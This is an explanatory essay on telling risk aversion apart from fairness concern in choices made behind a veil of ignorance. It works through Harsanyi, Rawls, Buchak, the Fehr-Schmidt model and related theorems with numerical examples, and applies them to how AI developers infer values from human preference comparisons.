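# Separating risk aversion from fairness concern when eliciting values for AI

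## Why a cautious choice and a fair choice can look the same

Developers of AI systems learn what people value partly by having them choose between options, including different ways a system could divide help, money or attention among several people. When people do not know which share will be their own, they often pick the more equal division. They may think it is fairer, or they may just be cautious, since anyone who might end up with the smallest share has a selfish reason to want that share to be large. Economists and political philosophers have argued for decades about how to separate the two motives. The question now has practical consequences because AI systems act on what their developers infer from such choices.

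A person who chooses for a group without knowing which position in it they will hold chooses behind a *veil of ignorance*. The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing without knowing their personal characteristics, their idea of a good life or their social circumstances (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). In experiments, participants know who they are and what amounts are at stake, and the only thing they don't know is their place in the group. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, had people behind such a veil choose the rule by which an AI assistant would help a group of four. Rawls expected people behind a veil to put the worst-off first, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to choose the largest overall return.

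Suppose an AI system is about to divide a benefit between two people. An equal rule would give each of them 50, while an unequal rule would give one 100 and the other 20. One of the two has to pick the rule, with an even chance of getting either share. The unequal rule produces more in total (120 against 100), so it would give the chooser 60 on average, against a certain 50 from the equal rule. Now suppose the chooser still picks the equal rule.

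### A chooser who fears the smaller share

Carol does not care what the other person gets. To her, the unequal rule is a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes with known probabilities, and the equal rule is a sure thing. In the standard theory, she compares them by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If each extra unit were worth the same to her, she would pick the unequal rule because its average of 60 beats a certain 50. If each extra unit is worth less to her than the one before, the drop from 50 to 20 can outweigh the larger rise from 50 to 100.

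Risk aversion is the willingness to give up some average gain for a safer outcome for oneself. Economists often describe it with a utility function that has constant relative risk aversion:

$$u(y) = \frac{y^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

Here y is the amount received and ρ (rho) sets how sharply the curve bends. When ρ = 1, the logarithm of y replaces the formula. When ρ = 0, the curve is a straight line and the person is risk neutral. "Constant relative" means that multiplying every amount by the same factor doesn't change the choice, so Carol would choose between a sure 50,000 and a gamble paying 100,000 or 20,000 just as she does with the smaller sums.

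She is indifferent between the two rules when

$$50^{1-\rho} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100^{1-\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 20^{1-\rho}$$

which happens at a ρ of about 0.65. (Setting ρ = 1 also balances the equation, but only because every term becomes 1, and the logarithm applies there instead.) Above 0.65 she takes the equal split. The table gives the sure amount that is worth as much to her as an even chance of 100 or 20, for several values of ρ.

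| ρ | Sure amount Carol values equally | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 100 and 20 |
| 0.5 | 52.4 | 100 and 20 |
| 0.65 | 50.0 | indifferent |
| 1 | 44.7 | 50 and 50 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 50 and 50 |

A ρ above 0.65 is not unusual. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and, after correcting for publication bias, found a mean of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. But those estimates come from data on people's consumption, while the threshold of 0.65 assumes that the benefit is all Carol has. If she has another 1,000 units of income and we run the same calculation on her total, she needs a ρ of nearly 14 to prefer the equal split. So, within expected utility theory, selfish caution explains her choice well when the benefit is a large part of her income, but poorly when it is a small part. Experimenters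 usually apply the formula to the payoff alone, as the rest of this example does.

The single number ρ also combines two possible reasons for Carol's choice. She may dislike uncertainty itself, or she may have little use for anything beyond the first 50. Both reasons concern only Carol. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that attitude to risk and the usefulness of extra amounts are distinct, although economic models often put both into one parameter.

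### A chooser who dislikes the gap

Frank is risk neutral, so he prefers an average of 60 to a certain 50 and would pick the unequal rule if he cared only about money. But he minds that one of the two people will end up with five times as much as the other. He has inequality aversion, a willingness to give up some gain (his own or the group's) for a more equal distribution among people. Inequality aversion is one form of fairness concern, which includes any preference about how benefits or chances are shared that is not a preference about one's own payoff.

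The best-known formula for it dates from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that a person i who gets x_i while another person j gets x_j has the utility

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

This is the person's own payoff, minus α (alpha) times any shortfall against the other person and minus β (beta) times any lead. In larger groups, the formula averages the shortfalls and leads over all the other members. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β lies between 0 and 1. With a β of 0.5, someone who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. With a β of 1, they would throw a dollar away to shrink their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper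 limit on α. Someone with an α of 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to make the other person 1.25 dollars poorer.

If Frank lands in the better place he has 100 and a lead of 80, which comes to 100 − 80β. In the worse place he has 20 and a shortfall of 80, which comes to 20 − 80α. Each has a probability of one half, so the unequal rule is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 80\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(20 - 80\alpha) = 60 - 40(\alpha + \beta)$$

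to him. The equal rule has no gap to subtract and is worth 50. Frank is indifferent when α + β = 0.25 and takes the equal split whenever the sum is higher.

That threshold is low enough that an α of 0.15 and a β of 0.10 meet it, yet someone with a β of 0.10 who could divide a sum with a stranger however they liked would keep all of it. (Giving away one unit lowers the giver's payoff by one and narrows the gap by two, so under this formula nobody gives until β reaches 0.5.) A distaste for inequality too weak to make Frank share anything can still determine his choice behind the veil, because there he gives up only 10 units of expected payoff to remove a gap of 80.

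Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 and 0.331. A risk-neutral person with those values would rate the unequal rule at about 28, far below 50. The raw medians are lower, at 0.12 and 0.26, but still put it at about 45. The estimates vary a great deal, and around 40% of those for α are zero or negative, so many people may have no aversion to being behind. Fehr and Schmidt's original calibration gave 30% of people an α of zero and everyone else at least 0.5, which implies that 70% would take the equal split here even without risk aversion. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that purely self-interested people are a minority, so Frank is at least as ordinary a person as Carol.

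The formula applies only to what people end up with. Someone who thinks fairness means giving everybody the same chance could find nothing wrong with one person getting 100 and another 20 if a fair coin decides who gets which.

### What one choice leaves open, and what a second one adds

If Carol has a ρ of 1 and Frank's α and β add up to 0.5, both pick 50 and 50, and an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which of them made it. Econometricians call this a failure of identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a model's parameters as identified when the observable data determine them uniquely. Here, that requires data that only one combination of motives could have produced. A larger sample does not help. Ten thousand more people choosing from the same two options would give a precise estimate of how many prefer the equal split, but that estimate would be just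 as consistent with a population of Carols as with a population of Franks.

Risk aversion and fairness concern can also produce the equal choice together when neither is strong enough alone. This happens for someone with a ρ of 0.5 and with α and β both at 0.05. Subtracting their dislike of the gap turns 100 and 20 into 96 and 16. Given their risk aversion, an even chance of those is worth about 47.6 for certain, less than the 50 on offer.

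Lowering the equal rule's payout does not help either. If the rule paid only 40 each, Carol would need a ρ of about 1.35 to choose it and Frank would need α + β of 0.5, both higher than before. A researcher who varies the payout this way learns how strong the motive is, but not whether it is risk aversion or fairness concern.

Removing the other person does help distinguish Carol from Frank. Suppose each is privately offered either 50 for certain or an even chance of 100 or 20, with nobody else receiving anything. Carol still takes the 50, because her calculation never included the other person. Frank now has nobody to be ahead of or behind, so the α and β terms drop out. He compares the gamble's expected value of 60 with the certain 50 and takes the gamble.

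Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2018), in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, built an experiment on this pairing. They argue that one can conclude very little about social preferences from a single choice behind the veil, because the choice also depends on the chooser's attitude to risk over their own wealth. They therefore use a private gamble with the same amounts and odds as a benchmark. A person who gives more to the poorer position behind the veil than to the bad outcome in the private gamble is "equity preferring", like Frank. A person who gives the same in both is "socially agnostic", like Carol. A person who gives less to the poorer position is "efficiency preferring", and might take the safe 50 when alone but choose 100 and 20 for a pair because the total is larger.

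The private gamble tells us more about Frank than about Carol. Someone who takes the 50 both times, as Carol does, might be only cautious or might be both cautious and fair-minded, and two yes-or-no answers aren't enough to tell which. A researcher can learn more by lowering the safe amount step by step until the person switches. With a ρ of 1, Carol switches at 44.7 in both settings. A person with the same ρ, and with α and β both at 0.05, also switches at 44.7 when alone but keeps the equal split behind the veil until it falls to about 39. The distance between the two switching points measures the fairness concern, provided that the person's attitude to risk is the same in both settings. Real answers do differ between the two kinds of question. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025)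 found stronger aversion to inequality in society than to personal risk among 300 people in the UK.

### Why the motive matters for training AI systems

Human comparisons are one of the main ways of training an AI system to behave as people want. In the basic method described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people see two responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these marks to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then adjust the system to produce responses that score well. This is now only one part of a longer training process, and developers also use comparisons made by other AI systems, in proportions they do not publish. Most human comparisons concern qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which involve neither risk nor sharing. But when the options divide a benefit differently, the mark records which one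 the person picked and not why, so Carol's and Frank's marks are identical as training data.

The reason for a choice matters once the system has to act in a different situation. Suppose it attributes Frank's equal split to caution and later makes a decision that affects only him. It will pick a certain 50 when he would have wanted the gamble, and he will lose a sixth of his expected gain each time. Mikaelson and colleagues consider an agent misaligned if it takes either too few or too many risks on a user's behalf. Conversely, if the system mistakes Carol's caution for a principle of equality, it will divide benefits among other people equally for a total of 100 when 120 was available, even though nobody endorsed that principle. Carol only wanted insurance for herself, though on Harsanyi's view a self-interested choice from behind the veil, including its caution, is already a moral judgment.

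## What Harsanyi and Rawls thought a choice behind the veil shows

Harsanyi and Rawls agreed that people who don't know their own position in a society are well suited to judge how it should divide things. They disagreed about what such people would choose, and about whether attitudes to risk should influence the choice. As Harsanyi noted in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he used this idea in his work on moral judgments before Rawls first did in 1957. Harsanyi's two main arguments appear in papers from 1953 and 1955.

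### An equal chance of being anyone

In the 1953 paper, Harsanyi imagined an observer who has to rank the possible arrangements of a society of n people, with the same chance, 1/n, of turning out to be each of them. This imagined chance of being one person or another is an *identity lottery*. The observer follows expected utility theory, so an arrangement in which person i has the utility u_i is worth

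$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

which is average utility. With a fixed number of people, the highest average is also the highest total, so the observer ends up a utilitarian. The equal chances aren't a forecast. Harsanyi used them to give everyone's interests the same weight, and Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, adopts them for the same reason.

Suppose the two people in the earlier example both have Carol's ρ of 1. Average utility is 3.91 with 50 each and 3.80 with 100 and 20, so the observer picks the equal split even though it produces 20 fewer units in total. The observer picks it because an extra unit adds five times as much utility for someone with 20 as for someone with 100, not because the gap itself matters to the observer. For any ρ, the ratio is 5 to the power of ρ.

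| ρ | Value of an extra unit to the person with 20, relative to the person with 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |

For Harsanyi, the curvature of the utility function that people reveal when they gamble determines how much extra weight the poor get. If a researcher removed that curvature from Carol's choice, believing that it measured only selfish caution, the remaining rule would rank outcomes by total money.

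Carol's choice is still not quite the one Harsanyi had in mind, because she applies her own utility function to both places, while his observer has to imagine being each person with that person's tastes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, trace this requirement to a footnote in his 1955 paper and find nothing like it in his 1953 paper. Without it, Carol's choice behind the veil shows only how she would want things divided if everyone had her tastes.

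### Adding up utilities without a veil

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from the 1955 paper, needs no observer and no veil. It has three main premises:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory.
2. The moral ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the two are morally equal.

Harsanyi proved that the moral value of an outcome is then a weighted sum of individual utilities:

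$$W = \sum_{i} a_i u_i$$

These premises allow some of the weights a_i to be negative. To make them all positive, Harsanyi suggested a stronger third premise: a lottery is morally better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The proof also assumes that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another, which Harsanyi did not state explicitly until 1992. For the weights to be equal, people's levels of well-being must also be comparable, and it must make no moral difference who has which level.

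Most of the reasoning fits into one example with a fair coin. In lottery A, heads gives two people 100 each and tails gives them 20 each. In lottery B, heads gives 100 to the first person and 20 to the second, and tails does the reverse. Each person has an even chance of 100 or 20 in both lotteries, so someone who looks only at their own prospects is indifferent. By the third premise, A and B are morally equal. By the second, the value of each lottery is the average value of its outcomes, so

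$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(100,100) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(20,20) = \tfrac{1}{2}W(100,20) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(20,100)$$

If we set the value of both people having 20 at zero, the value of raising both to 100 equals the value of raising only the first plus the value of raising only the second. The total value therefore can't include a term that depends on the gap between the two people.

Frank would reject this reasoning. He prefers A because B is certain to produce a gap. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to deny a premise of this kind. The theorem therefore gives Frank no reason to abandon his concern for equality, since one of its premises already rules out that concern. The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise instead, with an example about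 a coin toss.

### Rawls's case for the worst-off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls put people behind a thicker veil. They don't know how likely they are to end up in any social position, so they cannot calculate an average. They choose principles for the basic structure of society, meaning the main institutions that distribute what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls put basic liberties first and then argued for *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person does best.

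Rawls gave three conditions under which it is rational to choose by maximin:

- People cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.
- They have little interest in gains above the level that the safest option guarantees.
- The other options could leave them far below that level, in circumstances they could hardly accept.

Rawls also argued that people behind the veil must be able to keep their agreement once they find out who they are. They cannot agree in good faith to a principle that they could not live by if they turned out to be at the bottom of society. Rawls called this problem the strains of commitment, and it would arise even for people who enjoyed taking risks.

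The ban on probabilities is the most disputed part of Rawls's account. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think Rawls had no good grounds for it. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, explains that Rawls wanted principles that are not only impartial but also hold for people simply as moral persons, whatever their society's history, technology or economy. The chance of landing in each social class depends on all of those, so Rawls hid it from the people choosing behind the veil.

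Rawls denied that his case for maximin rests on an aversion to risk. His veil also hides people's own psychology from them, so they cannot act on a fear of risk that they don't know they have. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he called maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things" and promised reasons for the first that did not depend on the second. As Buchak reports his argument, utilitarianism makes an extreme psychological demand by requiring the worst-off to accept less so that people who already have more can gain even more. Maximin also requires a sacrifice, he argued, but from the better-off, who are more fortunate to begin with and can accept it more easily.

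That argument makes maximin a fairness concern, though a different one from Frank's. Frank objects to the gap itself, while Rawls asked whether the person at the bottom could accept the arrangement. Rawls's second condition, that the chooser cares little about anything above a guaranteed level, is harder to separate from caution as economists measure it. Such a person's utility function flattens sharply at that level, so they would turn down private gambles just as Carol does.

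Carol's choice is also a poor test of Rawls's argument, because he gave no reason to expect maximin from people who know the odds and face modest stakes. Carol knows that her chance of each place is one half, and at worst she gets a share of 20 instead of 50. Laboratory tests of maximin that state the odds and use modest sums are poor tests for the same reason.

### The exchange over maximin

Harsanyi objected that choosing by maximin behind the veil amounts to extreme risk aversion. Under the formula for ρ, even a chooser with a ρ of 10 would value an even chance of 100 or 20 at 21.6, slightly above the maximin value of 20. The figure approaches 20 only as ρ grows without limit.

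In Harsanyi's kind of counterexample, a person can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in another city. Taking the excellent job means catching a plane, which has a tiny chance of crashing. The worst outcome of moving is death, so anyone who chooses by maximin takes the dull job, however good the other one is and however safe the plane. Harsanyi thought this choice was irrational, and that judging a whole society by maximin would be just as irrational. Suppose that one rule gives two people 50 each and another gives one of them 49 and the other a million. Maximin favours the first rule. A selfish chooser with an even chance of being either person would need a ρ of about 35 to agree, far above the averages that Elminejad and colleagues found.

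Rawls replied in a 1974 paper, although it came out before Harsanyi's article did. He had separated the standard of fairness from the rule for uncertain choices, so he could agree that maximin is a bad way to choose a job. He meant the standard to apply to the basic structure of society, where the worst positions last a lifetime and everyone has to be able to accept the terms.

This answers the example of the plane better than the example of the million. In the latter, nobody at 49 has an intolerable life that they would have escaped at 50, so the strains of commitment give no reason to choose the equal rule. Buchak makes a related criticism. She agrees with Rawls that we have a special duty to justify an arrangement to the people who do worst under it, but the better-off need a justification too, and they might not easily accept losing 2,000 units of well-being so that the worst-off can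 gain 10. Rawls's argument from acceptance supports giving the worst-off more weight than others, but does not show that they should get all the weight.

### Do utilities from gambles measure welfare?

Both of Harsanyi's arguments end with a sum of utilities, and the utilities come from choices between lotteries. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these numbers need not measure how well people's lives go. Many different scales would rank a person's sure outcomes in the same order. Expected utility theory uses the only one, apart from the choice of zero and unit, on which the person always chooses the lottery with the highest expected value. Equal steps on that scale need not be equal gains in welfare.

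Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a simple case in which utility is the square root of well-being. They compare an outcome in which two people have five units of well-being each with one in which one person has ten and the other has zero. Total well-being is ten in both outcomes, but the utilities add up to 4.5 in the equal one and 3.2 in the unequal one. Anyone who ranks outcomes by this sum of utilities gives priority to the worse off and is not a utilitarian.

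The same difficulty applies to Carol's ρ. If it reflects how extra units become less useful the more a person has, someone with 20 units gains five times as much from another unit as someone with 100. If she only dislikes uncertainty, the two gain equally, and counting the poorer person's gain five times as heavily gives them a priority that has nothing to do with their needs.

Sen had argued that when someone talks about welfare, they need not mean the numbers inferred from lotteries. Harsanyi never really answered this. He replied that Sen would still use those numbers to evaluate policies and was only refusing to call them welfare, which he called a "camouflage operation". Greaves concludes that Harsanyi failed to grasp the point, but she defends his position anyway. Before decision theory, she argues, "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity. Similarly, if someone says that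 one box is twice the size of another, the word "size" doesn't specify whether they mean height, the area of a side or volume. Harsanyi chose one way of making well-being precise and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on that reading. Greaves tentatively concludes that there was no separate, exact quantity for him to miss, and that the dispute is about the meaning of a word. She also accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem by itself supports only a weighted form of utilitarianism, because utilities inferred from each person's own choices are not comparable between people.

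Another reply is that people should be neutral about risks to their well-being, so that equal gains in well-being add equal utility. This seems implausible at first, because an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it would then be as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for neutrality. Given Harsanyi's premises and impartiality between people, there has to be a single correct attitude to risk for everyone, and neutrality is the natural candidate because it is symmetrical. But many people would rather give up one of the premises than accept that there is only one correct attitude to risk.

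Greaves's reply supports Harsanyi's use of the word "utilitarian" better than it supports his weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list other ways to measure well-being, including asking how many years in one state are worth a year in a better one. These can give different numbers than gambles do. If "well-being" could mean any of these measures, a developer still has to choose which one an AI system should add up, and that choice affects how much weight the poor get.

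### Whether caution belongs in the judgment

Kariv and Zame (2008), in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, question whether a choice behind the veil has any special moral standing. They prove that, under certain conditions, it depends only on two ordinary kinds of preference, which are how the chooser ranks private gambles and how they rank sure distributions when they know their own place. Each distribution behind the veil is replaced with the amount that the chooser would find equally good for themselves if everyone else got nothing, and the result is treated as a private gamble. Kariv and Zame conclude that if attitudes to risk and to other people are matters of taste, so are choices behind the veil.

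The theorem's conditions exclude more people than they may seem to. One condition is that no distribution is worse than everybody getting nothing. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, anyone with a positive α violates it, because they would rather both people got nothing than have the other person get 100 while they get nothing. (The method still works for Frank's choice between 50 each and 100 and 20, as long as his α is no more than 0.25.) The theorem applies to real people answering a researcher's questions, who keep their own tastes and are the people developers learn from. It doesn't apply to an ideal observer, because Harsanyi's observer takes on other people's tastes and Rawls's people don't know their own.

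Buchak would neither keep Carol's attitude to risk nor remove it. She would replace it with the caution we owe to a stranger. Her theory separates caution from the usefulness of extra amounts, which ρ combines. A person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that improvement and r describes the person's attitude to risk. If each unit is equally useful, an even chance of 100 or 20 is worth

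$$20 + r(\tfrac{1}{2}) \times 80$$

A risk-neutral person has r(½) = ½ and values the gamble at 60. Someone with r(p) = p², Buchak's example of a cautious attitude, values it at 40. Someone who follows maximin gives uncertain gains no weight and values it at 20. A person prefers the certain 50 whenever their r(½) is below 0.375. Buchak thinks a wide range of these attitudes is reasonable when people choose for themselves.

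Buchak thinks that choosing for someone else calls for more caution than choosing for ourselves. She imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly ease a pulled muscle. People could reasonably choose either for themselves, but she thinks we should give the acquaintance ice unless we know that he would take the risk. There is no similar default for ordinary tastes, such as when we don't know whether he likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream.

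Buchak draws the Risk Principle from such cases: when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose as though they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This is less extreme than maximin because it rules out unreasonable caution, such as never leaving home for fear of a car accident. Buchak gives everyone this default attitude behind the veil. Its extra weight on bad outcomes then becomes extra weight on people who are badly off compared with others. If r(p) = p² were the default, the worse-off of two people would get three quarters of the weight and the better-off one quarter. She calls this view *relative prioritarianism*.

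Buchak's explanation would also explain why many people are more willing to accept risk for themselves than inequality among others. She cites a health study by Eric Nord in which people counted the interests of the worst-off about five times as much as those of the best-off, though most were not that cautious for themselves. Cooper and colleagues' finding about life satisfaction fits this pattern too. However, Frank's dislike of gaps would produce the same pattern, so these results don't favour Buchak's explanation over a simple concern for equality.

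Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, found trouble when the results of a policy are themselves uncertain. In one of his examples, two equally likely states of the world give Cat and Dan these levels of well-being:

| Policy | State 1: Cat, Dan | State 2: Cat, Dan |
|---|---|---|
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 |

Cat and Dan are equally cautious, and each gives three quarters of the weight to their own worse state. Policy E is worth 32 to each and F is worth 31, so both prefer E. An observer behind the veil is equally likely to be Cat or Dan in either state. With the same kind of caution, the observer values E at 30 and F at 31, and so chooses F even though Cat and Dan both prefer E. Nebel also gives a case in which the observer picks a policy that leads to a worse distribution in every state, even by Buchak's own standard. Harsanyi's observer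 avoids both results because averaging over people first gives the same answer as averaging over states first. Buchak's article deals only with policies whose results are certain, so Nebel's examples count against extending her argument rather than against her stated conclusion. But AI systems, like governments, rarely know exactly what their decisions will lead to, so applying her argument to them would require the extension.

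Weithman objects to using the equal chances for Rawls's question because people behind the veil would have to know how many people would end up in each social position under every principle they might choose. That depends on wages, technology and what people want from work, and Weithman doubts that anyone could know it. Buchak replies that such knowledge would not bias anyone, so there would be no reason to hide it if it were available. Weithman answers that even if it biased no one, principles for a whole society should not depend on such accidents. He allows that Buchak's approach may suit other questions, and dividing a known benefit among a known number of people could well be one of them.

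The Risk Principle is also open to doubt. The weight it gives the worse-off depends on where reasonable caution ends, and Buchak admits that this limit is hard to place exactly. She considers using a society's typical attitude to risk instead. People tend to give extra weight to small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes, so this would favour the very best-off as well as the very worst-off.

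None of these views justifies copying Carol's choice when an AI system divides a benefit between strangers. Suppose the strangers both have a ρ of 0.5. On Harsanyi's view, the system should use their utilities instead of hers and give them 100 and 20. On Rawls's view, fear of risk was never a reason for the equal split. On Buchak's view, the system should defer to the strangers' own attitudes to risk if it knows them, and otherwise use the cautious default. Carol's attitude to risk does matter when the system acts for her, and on Harsanyi's view it also matters when she is one of the people sharing the benefit. A researcher therefore has good reason to measure attitudes to risk separately, even if they think caution belongs in a moral judgment.

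## Whether the two motives can be told apart in principle

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi concerns a case in which two people, say Ida and Jon, equally want a good that only one of them can have. One policy gives it to Ida, while another tosses a fair coin for it. Harsanyi's theory rates the two policies equally because either way one person gets the good and the other doesn't. Diamond's point, as Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009) explain it in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, is that a fair-minded person might prefer the coin toss because it gives both of them a chance.

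Someone who prefers the coin toss cares about *ex ante* fairness, which is equality in people's chances before anyone knows the result. The toss does not improve *ex post* fairness, which is equality in what people end up with, because one person still gets the good and the other gets nothing. Frank's dislike of gaps is a concern for ex post fairness, so it gives him no reason to prefer the coin toss to the gift. A researcher therefore has to separate caution from two kinds of fairness concern, which can favour different choices.

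Diamond's preference conflicts with the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory. If "Ida has it" and "Jon has it" are equally good, the axiom implies that a coin toss between them is exactly as good as either. Harsanyi doubted that tossing coins made anything fairer, and added that a great lottery before birth had, in effect, already given everyone an equal chance of being Ida. He also argued that people who act for others should follow "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), Sen answered that a higher standard need not include the independence axiom.

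The lottery before birth is a weak reply to Jon. It is imaginary, and even if it had taken place, he would already have lost it when someone decided to give the good to Ida. A better defence of the axiom, which Grant and colleagues attribute to the philosopher John Broome, includes the method of allocation in the outcome. "Ida has it after a fair toss" then differs from "Ida has it as a gift", and preferring the toss no longer violates the axiom. But the axiom then rules out much less, because someone can explain away almost any violation by describing the outcomes in more detail.

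### Separating who you are from what happens to you

Harsanyi's observer faces an identity lottery over being Ida or Jon. Ida and Jon themselves face an outcome lottery, such as a real coin toss for the good. Harsanyi treated the two as equivalent. Grant and colleagues keep them apart and ask what remains of his argument. They make three main assumptions:

- When the observer imagines being Ida, she ranks outcome lotteries as Ida does.
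- Ida and Jon each follow the independence axiom for outcome lotteries.
- The observer follows it for identity lotteries.

They also assume that people disagree: whenever one person prefers one outcome lottery to another, someone else has the opposite preference. The observer then values a policy at

$$V = \sum_i z_i\,\varphi_i(U_i)$$

Here z_i is the observer's chance of being person i, and U_i is that person's expected utility. The function φ_i (phi) converts that utility to the observer's scale. If every φ_i is a straight line, the formula is Harsanyi's weighted sum. If φ_i bends downwards, as a square root does, the observer gives extra weight to raising a low expected utility.

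Grant and colleagues illustrate this with four small tables, combined in the first three columns below. In each case, the observer has a one-half chance of having the good. The remaining columns give each policy's value if having the good is worth 1 to either person and not having it is worth 0. "Curved" means φ is a square root.

| Policy | Who the observer will be | Who gets the good | Both φ straight | Both φ curved | Only Ida's φ curved |
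|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Ida or Jon, even chance | Ida | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b | Ida or Jon, even chance | winner of a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| c | Ida | winner of a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| d | Jon | winner of a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

If both functions are straight, the observer doesn't care which policy she faces. If both are curved, she prefers the coin toss in b to the gift in a, as Diamond did. Grant and colleagues prove that every φ_i bends this way (or is at least straight) exactly when the observer never prefers an imaginary lottery over identities to a matching real one over outcomes. In the last column, she would rather face the coin toss as Ida than as Jon, because she thinks the good is worth the same to both but Ida is more comfortable with the risk. The functions have the same shape for everyone exactly when the observer doesn't mind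 as whom she faces such a risk.

If the observer treats the two kinds of lottery as equivalent, every φ_i must be a straight line, which removes both her concern for fairness and her ability to allow for Ida's and Jon's different attitudes to risk. Without that assumption, she can ignore those differences and still care about fairness, as in the column where both functions are curved. The two concerns can conflict. If everyone hated living with uncertainty, an observer who didn't mind the imaginary lottery might prefer a society that settled people's fates at birth.

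This theorem separates fairness from the affected people's attitudes to risk, but not fully from the observer's own caution. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024) interprets the same kind of curve as risk aversion about which person one turns out to be, with Harsanyi's rule at one extreme and Rawls's at the other. An observer who thinks chances should be equal can have the same curve φ as one who is risk-averse about which person she will be.

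Carol's ordinary caution is easier to rule out. She applies her own tastes to every position, so all four policies give her the same even chance of the good, and she is indifferent among them whatever her ρ. If a participant in an experiment prefers b to a, caution about their own payoff cannot be the reason.

This theory cannot represent Frank either. V depends only on each person's own expected utility, so it gives the same value to a coin flip that makes two people rich or poor together and one that makes one rich and the other poor. In a companion paper, Grant and colleagues studied rules that favour ex post equality. Under certain technical assumptions, only utilitarian rules belong to both families.

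### Predicting a choice behind the veil

Kariv and Zame do make room for some concern about ex post fairness. Their theorem, that private gambles and sure distributions together determine choices behind the veil, rests on three conditions:

- **Weak independence:** replacing each possible outcome of a lottery with one that the chooser likes at least as much never makes the lottery worse.
- **Worst outcome:** no distribution is worse than everybody getting nothing.
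- **Self-regard:** for any distribution, there is some sum that the chooser would like at least as much if they got it and everyone else got nothing.

The worst-outcome and self-regard conditions guarantee that every distribution has a *selfish equivalent*, the private sum that the chooser finds exactly as good. Weak independence then lets a researcher replace each distribution with its selfish equivalent, which turns the choice behind the veil into a private gamble.

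A chooser with an α of 0 and a β of 0.25 doesn't mind being behind but mildly dislikes being ahead. Getting an amount s while the other person gets nothing is worth s − 0.25s, or 0.75s, to them. Dividing the value of each distribution by 0.75 therefore gives its selfish equivalent.

| Chooser's share, other's share | Value to the chooser | Selfish equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 20 | 80 | 106.7 |
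| 20, 100 | 20 | 26.7 |
| 50, 50 | 50 | 66.7 |

Behind the veil, the unequal rule is a private gamble with an even chance of 106.7 or 26.7, while the equal rule gives a certain 66.7. The gamble also averages 66.7, so a chooser with a ρ of 0 is indifferent. With a ρ of 0.5, the gamble is worth only 60, and the chooser takes the equal split. They would still take it if it paid as little as 45 each. When alone, the same person takes a certain sum over the gamble only if it is above 52.4. A researcher could predict the 45 without asking any questions behind the veil, then test the prediction.

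A perfectly selfish chooser values every distribution at exactly their own share. Their choice behind the veil is then the same as in the private gamble, so the benchmark Heufer and colleagues used follows from the theorem.

The proof fails for anyone whose α is above zero, because they violate the worst-outcome condition. If their α is 0.5, for example, getting 20 while the other person gets 100 is worse than any sum of zero or more, so that distribution has no selfish equivalent.

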